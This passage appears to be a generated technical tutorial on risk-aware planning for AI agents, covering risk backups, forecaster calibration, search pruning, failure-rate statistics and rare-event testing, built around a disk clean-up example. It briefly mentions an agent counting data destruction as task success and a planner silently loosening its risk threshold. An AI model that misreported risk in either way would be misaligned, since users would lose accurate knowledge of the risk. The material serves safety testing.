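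Calibration depends on how common harm is. If half the actions in a test set are harmful, the same forecaster's alarms are right 90% of the time. A designer who used that 90% figure in a setting where 1% of actions are harmful would overstate the risk of a flagged action by a factor of about eleven.

*NEXUS* (2026) shows how a designer can calibrate a risk score after training. Its model scores each plan using nine features, such as the plan's length and whether it includes irreversible steps. The system then adjusts the scores to match the share of unsafe plans in separate data. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression with any curve that never falls. Neither method can correct a bad ranking, because a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. When a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the score determines whether the system blocks the plan or asks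 the user. Using the score this way made the choice of response correct 27 percentage points more often.

#### Numerical estimates

An agent's stated confidence can have little connection to whether it succeeds. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, for the probability that its current attempt would succeed. In recordings from the household game ALFWorld, the agent gave a step from a successful attempt higher confidence than a step from a failed one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

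Hathidara then trained the agent with the reward

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance of success is 70%, an answer of 70% earns 0.79 on average, while 100% earns 0.70 and 50% earns 0.75. In live training, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12.

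The improvement may be of less use to a planner than it seems, because the trained agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is closer to what a planner needs when choosing among actions. Its confidence was also an estimate of task success, so Script could destroy the shared data and still count as a success.

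Models can forecast better when they have relevant data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models saw the success rates of other AI agents on security tasks, then estimated how often a new agent would succeed. Their calibration errors were 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the largest error occurred when the agent was better than all the examples. For the clean-up, this suggests giving the forecaster the log of past runs before asking how often Script reaches the shared folder. If the log contained no disasters, the forecaster would still have to guess how likely the most serious outcome is.

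#### Estimates in words

Language models often describe risks in words, and another model may then have to turn those words into numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability they assigned to each of 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do but generally gave higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a forecaster wrote that Script could "possibly" destroy the data, a planner that used 51% would give Script a mean harm of 51 instead of 1.

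Converting numbers to words causes errors too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models that had to choose among seven expressions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same expression when given the same input again, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Giving them the exact likelihood didn't solve the problem. The lowest likelihood tested was 5%, so the results don't show how models would describe Script's 1%. A designer can avoid both conversions by asking for a number and passing it directly to the planner.

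### When to discard a branch for good

A search can save time by discarding branches with poor scores, but it can't correct a wrong score once it has discarded the branch. In their paper on the *PAC-CF* method, Qian, Chen and colleagues (April 2026) show that scoring each branch repeatedly may not prevent the search from discarding the best one. They had a language model choose the next city on 24 routes of 50 cities each, and looked at decisions where the best next city wasn't the nearest. When they averaged 16 scores for each candidate, the best city still ranked only fifth on average. Keeping the top four candidates discarded it 64% of the time, compared with 58% when they used a single score.

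If each score has a consistent bias of up to L points, the difference between two scores can be off by up to 2L. One branch is certain to be worse than another only if its measured score is more than 2L lower. The true gap must exceed 4L to guarantee a measured gap that large. With a bias of up to 5 points, the true gap must exceed 20 points, and repeating the scoring does not lower that threshold.

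PAC-CF doesn't require L. It keeps every branch whose score is within a certain distance of the best, rather than a fixed number of branches. To set that distance, Qian and colleagues run the original search on practice tasks and then use a verifier to find the branches that led to a correct solution. At each decision, they measure how far the best of these branches fell below the top score. They take the largest gap in each task and choose a distance that covers that gap in 95% of tasks. In one example, the branches scored 82, 80 and 76, and only the last led to a solution, so a distance of 6 or more would keep it.

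For new tasks of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that this rule keeps a working branch at every decision where the original search had one. As with DreamGuard's threshold, using the largest value from each run makes the guarantee cover the whole run. But the guarantee applies only to decisions on the path the original search would have taken, and the search may leave that path once PAC-CF discards branches.

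Qian and colleagues tested PAC-CF with five search methods on number puzzles, block-stacking and tool use. PAC-CF reduced model requests by 6% to 9% on average. Task performance rose by about 1 percentage point with a budget of 100 requests and by 0.2 points with 500, although the second difference was within the margin of error.

These tests measured task success, not harm. To use the same method for safety, a designer would need practice tasks with known safe branches. The designer would then measure how much riskier the forecaster rated the best safe branch than the branch it rated safest. Allowing that distance in the search would make it less likely to discard every safe plan because of false alarms. The distance wouldn't limit how many dangerous branches the search keeps. A less reliable forecaster would require a larger distance, which would let more dangerous branches through.

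## Choosing a backup and testing the planner

The backups measure different things, so a designer should decide what to measure before choosing one.

### From the harm to the limit

The designer first lists the possible harms and who would bear each one. Compress and Prune affect people who use the server, while Script can destroy the data of other teams, who gain nothing from the free space. If the planner adds these harms into one number, it can trade one group's losses against another's. Wongpiromsarn avoids this by giving each requirement its own harm cost, risk measure and threshold. The planner then works out how far each plan exceeds each threshold:

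excess = max(measured risk − threshold, 0).

Suppose one requirement limits the probability of destroying other teams' data to 0.5%, and another limits the mean harm to the server's own users to 3.5. Script exceeds the first limit by 0.5 percentage points, Compress exceeds the second by 0.5, and Prune meets both. The designer can rank the requirements for cases where no plan meets them all, or leave two of them unranked if neither is clearly more important.

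The next decision is whether to consider only how often failures happen or also how severe they are. Majumdar and Pavone argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) that a limit on failure probability suits events that either happen or don't, such as collisions. It works badly when some failures are far worse than others. In their example, one controller has possible costs of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has possible costs of 1, 1.99 and 10 billion with the same probabilities. Value at risk at the worst 30% is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimized it would pick the second.

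Majumdar and Pavone also warn against scoring plans by the mean plus the variance, a popular measure in robotics. With four equally likely outcomes, a plan with harms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.75, and a plan with harms of 2, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.44. The planner chooses the second plan because its score is lower, although it is never better and sometimes worse. A designer can test any measure for this fault by lowering the harm of one outcome and checking that the score doesn't rise.

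The designer then decides whether the limit covers one decision, a whole run or all of the agent's runs. If 1,000 servers each run the agent once a day, a 0.1% risk per run means about one failure a day. Reducing that to one a year would require a limit of about one in 365,000 per run. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that at the scale people use these models, events that nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent.

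These decisions narrow the choice of backup:

| What the designer wants to limit | Backup |
|---|---|
| Total harm over many runs | Mean |
| Mean harm when the probabilities are doubtful | Mean under the worst plausible model |
| Probability that a particular event ever happens | Execution risk |
| Average harm in the worst runs | Static CVaR, with the harm so far in the state |
| Severe harm from any state, over a few steps | Nested CVaR |
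| Harm that an attacker could cause, or that must never happen | Worst case |

Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested measures for any task with several steps, because the agent then has no reason to abandon its plan. They concede that the scores are harder to interpret. Nested CVaR also becomes more cautious with every chance node, so their advice is more convincing for shallow trees than for deep ones.

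The designer chooses the limit last, but should still set it before seeing how the plans score. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick a limit that lets their favourite plan through. It also helps to state the limit in terms that the people at risk, here the other teams, can judge, such as "one lost folder in 200 clean-ups" rather than "a nested CVaR of 40".

### The clean-up under seven measures

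| Backup | Compress | Prune | Script | Limit | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 1 | 20 | Script |
| Static CVaR, worst 10% | 4 | 30 | 10 | 20 | Script |
| Static CVaR, worst 1% | 4 | 30 | 100 | 20 | Compress |
| Nested CVaR, alpha 0.1 | 4 | 30 | 100 | 20 | Compress |
| Worst case | 4 | 30 | 100 | 20 | Compress |
| Probability of harm of 50 or more | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | Prune |
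| Probability of harm of 20 or more | 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | Compress |

Every row is correct, and each plan is chosen at least once. The first five rows even use the same limit. If the designer raised it to 40, all three Compress choices would change to Prune.

Over 1,000 clean-ups, Compress would inconvenience people every time, for a total harm of 4,000. Prune would do somebody 30 units of harm about 100 times, for a total of 3,000. Script would do the least harm in total, about 1,000, but all of it would fall on roughly ten teams that lost their data. Whether that is better than 1,000 small annoyances is a value judgment that we can't settle by improving the search algorithm.

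Majumdar and Pavone imagine a certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the harm the robot might cause. If one unit of harm costs $1,000, Script's owner would deposit $1,000 under the mean, $10,000 under static CVaR at the worst 10%, and $100,000 under the worst case. A deposit of $1,000 per owner is enough on average for an insurer with thousands of owners, but a team that lost its data and could draw on only that one deposit would be 99% short.

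### Checking the search against exact answers

The first test is a tree small enough to solve by hand. The clean-up tree works well because common mistakes give different scores. For nested CVaR at alpha 0.2, Script should score 25.

| Score for Script | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | The code averages the least harmful outcomes |
| 1 | The code ignores alpha and backs up the mean |
| 1.56 | The code treats 0.2 as a confidence level and averages the worst 80% |
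| 5 | The code applies CVaR once, to the whole run |
| 100 | The code weights all outcomes equally, or takes the maximum |

The designer should also add an action node with two options, such as continuing the script at the shared folder or stopping it there for a harm of 20. Under the mean backup, Script should still score 1, because continuing has a mean harm of only 10. If Script scores 1.5, the search has probably split its visits evenly between the two actions and averaged the results.

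Trinh and colleagues used a two-step treasure game in this way. The correct root value was 2. UCT and its two variants were each off by exactly 12, while CATSO was off by 0.02 and PATSO had no error. Noise is unlikely to produce the same error three times. The difference between the safe reward of 2 and the loss of 10 from a failed treasure hunt is also 12, so those three planners had picked the wrong branch.

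### Changing one setting at a time

Search depth, the number of simulations and alpha can all change the chosen plan, and their effects can cancel. A deeper search with the same number of simulations visits each late node less often. The extra chance nodes raise nested CVaR, but the search also misses rare outcomes, which lowers it, so the score may look stable even when both effects are large.

Scores should settle as the number of simulations increases. A tail average or worst case that keeps rising means the search is still finding new bad outcomes. If the planner's choices get worse with more simulations, the likely causes are a leaf evaluator with consistent errors or averages that include too many exploratory moves.

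To test the effect of depth, the designer can model the same risk as one step and then as two. Script's static CVaR at alpha 0.1 should be 10 in both cases, while its nested CVaR rises from 10 to 100. This test separates the effect of how the world model divides a risk into steps from the effect of looking further ahead.

As alpha rises, the score should never increase, and at 1 it should equal the mean. Below 1, the choice of plan can be very sensitive to alpha. With nested CVaR and a limit of 20, the planner picks Compress at alpha 0.1, Prune at 0.2 and Script at 0.5. A designer who finds this should report the results for the whole range, since a single result would hide how much the choice depends on a setting that few people have strong views about.

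### Planting a rare harm

A planner can pass these tests and still miss rare harms in a larger tree, so the designer should add a rare harm to such a tree and check whether it changes the score at the root. In the shortcut task that Trinh and colleagues used, wind had a 2% chance of pushing the agent off a cliff from certain squares. UCT fell about 4% of the time, which matches a route through two windy squares, so the hazard hadn't stopped it from taking the shortcut.

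Suppose the designer plants a disaster that a dangerous action has a 1% chance of causing, then runs the search 100 times with 300 simulations of that action each time. About 95 of the searches should find the disaster. If far fewer do, the world model may not be generating it at the right rate, or the search may be discarding the branch. If the searches find it but the root score doesn't change, the backup is removing its effect, for example by merging it with milder outcomes. Counting how often the disaster appears at each stage shows which one to fix.

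When testing a language-model agent, the designer should put the harm in the test environment, because writing it into the search tree by hand would skip the step most likely to fail, which is the model predicting the harm. For example, the designer could put a link to a shared folder in a sandbox's temporary directory without telling the agent. Some sandboxes should contain harmless links, so that a planner can't pass by treating every link as dangerous.

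### Comparing predictions with results

The planner's predictions should match what happens when it acts, at least in a sandbox, and the comparison has to use the same measure as the planner. After 1,000 runs of Script, the mean harm should be about 1, and the worst 100 runs should average about 10, give or take 3. A nested CVaR of 100 is also correct, but comparing it with that 10 would wrongly suggest an error. To check a nested score, the tester has to restore the sandbox to each chance node, run it many times from there, and combine the results step by step.

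If harm is higher than predicted for every action, the world model or the leaf evaluator probably underestimates harm. If it is higher than predicted only for the actions the planner chose, selection is the more likely cause. The tester can tell these apart only by also running some actions the planner rejected.

For runs with several decisions, the planner should log its remaining risk budget each time it plans. If a 1% limit still shows as 1% after the agent has taken a risk, the planner is renewing the limit. Under a limit on mean harm, the budget can legitimately rise after an unlucky outcome, as it does in Threshold UCT, but the probability-weighted average of the budgets across all possible outcomes must still equal the budget before them.

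### How many runs a claim needs

If a planner never fails in 300 independent runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. A planner with a failure rate of exactly 1% would get through 300 runs without failing only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. When no run fails, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. If one run fails, the minimum number of runs needed to show that the rate is below 1% rises from 299 to 473.

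One failure in 100 runs gives an observed rate of 1%, but it is weak evidence that the true rate is that low. The two-sided 95% interval extends to about 5.4%, and the one-sided limit, the kind used for the 300 runs, is 4.7%. The usual formula, the mean plus or minus two standard errors, gives a range from −1% to 3%. The upper end is too low, and the lower end is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative.

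With no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero. Moss and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.00 ± 0.00 for ConstrainedZero on aircraft collision avoidance, based on 100 runs. The true rate could be almost 3%, three times the target. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often 95% intervals contained the true rate for yes-or-no results. With 15 samples, intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data, contained it 69% of the time, and Wilson intervals 96%. With 100 samples, the figures were 91% and 95%.

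These calculations assume independent runs. The tests of CATSO and PATSO had 10,000 runs per task, but those runs came from only 50 searches. Where PATSO had no catastrophes, the runs are strong evidence that the plans it recommended were safe, but up to 5.8% of its searches could still recommend a dangerous plan. Running the clean-up 300 times on copies of one disk would have the same weakness.

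Repeating the test until the planner passes also invalidates the result. If a designer tests ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through 300 runs without a failure.

### Finding failures too rare to sample

Direct testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million samples. A tester can instead steer a simulator towards failures. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure.

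Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A second planner controls the disturbances around the unchanged system under test, such as wind, sensor noise or other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses MCTS for this second planner, which searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Probability matters because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. For example, learning that a car can't avoid an oncoming driver who swerves at the last moment doesn't help the car's designer much.

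Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers. They also searched for cases where ACAS X failed and the older system didn't. The same comparison would help a designer changing a planner's backup, since a more cautious backup can still introduce new failures.

A search can find no failures even when some exist, and the probability of the most likely failure can be much lower than the overall risk. If the most likely path to a disaster has a 0.1% chance and 50 other paths have a 0.05% chance each, the total is 2.6%. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that failure searches tend to converge on a single failure.

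Importance sampling can estimate the total, provided the altered simulator reaches every important kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens when it doesn't. Suppose data can be lost in two ways, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The tester makes the first common but accidentally makes the second ten times rarer. In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, the second never appears and the estimate is around 0.01%, half the true rate. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 10 and the estimate jumps to about 1%, roughly 50 times the true rate. The method is still right on average, but most testers would see a steady estimate that makes the system look safer than it is.

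Liu and colleagues leave the probabilities unchanged. Their method pauses a language model's responses partway and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies some responses and drops others to focus effort on the promising groups. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is right on average even if the grouping is poor.

The same idea would work for an agent if the tester can copy a sandbox mid-run. Of 100 runs of Script, about 90 stay in the temporary directories and 10 reach the shared folder. The tester keeps 50 of the 90, with a weight of 0.9/50 = 0.018 each, and copies the 10 until there are 50, with a weight of 0.1/50 = 0.002 each. About five of the 50 runs that reached the shared folder destroy the data, so the estimate is 5 × 0.002 = 1%. The estimate's typical error is about half a percentage point, compared with one percentage point for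 100 ordinary runs.

Liu and colleagues define the rare event as a score above a threshold, usually from a learned evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 and the true rate is one in 100,000, false alarms will outnumber real events by about ten to one, and more efficient sampling will only measure the false alarms more precisely.

The simulator limits all these methods in a similar way. If the script reaches the shared folder 10% of the time in the simulator but 20% of the time in reality, the estimated risk is half what it should be, however small its sampling error. The tester can check the more common steps against reality. A few hundred real runs would show whether the script reaches the folder 10% of the time, even if none of them destroyed anything. The final claim should then give both the upper limit on the risk that real runs support and the lower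 estimate that depends on the simulator.

### When no action meets the limit

Sometimes every action exceeds a risk limit. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway where the speed limit is 65 mph but most people drive at 80. A self-driving car there may increase the risk of an accident whether it obeys the speed limit or keeps up with traffic. In the clean-up, suppose the probability of destroying data must be at most 0.5% and the mean harm at most 2.5. Compress and Prune exceed the limit on mean harm, and Script exceeds the limit on the probability of destroying data.

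The planner should first check whether it has searched too little. If an action hasn't failed in 50 simulations, its risk could still be as high as 5.8%, and more simulations may bring that upper bound under the limit. They won't help if the estimate itself has settled above the limit.

Gathering information is the best option when the agent can harmlessly learn a fact that separates the safe cases from the dangerous ones. The earlier plan of checking for links before choosing between Script and Prune meets both limits, which none of the original three plans did.

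If the agent can't find out for itself, it should ask a person who can supply what is missing. An administrator may know where the links lead. But if the agent needs permission to exceed a limit, it should ask someone who can speak for the people at risk. The owner of the full disk can accept slower files, but can't reasonably accept the loss of another team's data.

When nobody answers in time, the agent should refuse the task if stopping is safer than continuing. Stopping needs its own harm estimate, because a full disk can lose data and a half-finished script can leave files in the wrong place. The carbon storage agent that Moss and colleagues tested could make further observations or stop the project, so its planner could compare those options with drilling. When even stopping exceeds the limit, the least harmful action may be the only sensible one, but the planner shouldn't label it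 acceptable.

In each case the planner should report which limit it couldn't meet, how far each action exceeds it, and what might change the result. For the clean-up, it could report, "No plan meets both limits. Prune exceeds the limit on mean harm by 0.5 and Compress by 1.5. Script exceeds the limit on data loss by 0.5 percentage points. Checking for links first may solve this." A planner that loosens its threshold when no action qualifies, as ConstrainedZero does, should report both the original threshold and the one it used. Otherwise a user who set a 1% limit could see an approved action with a 5% risk and assume it met that limit.
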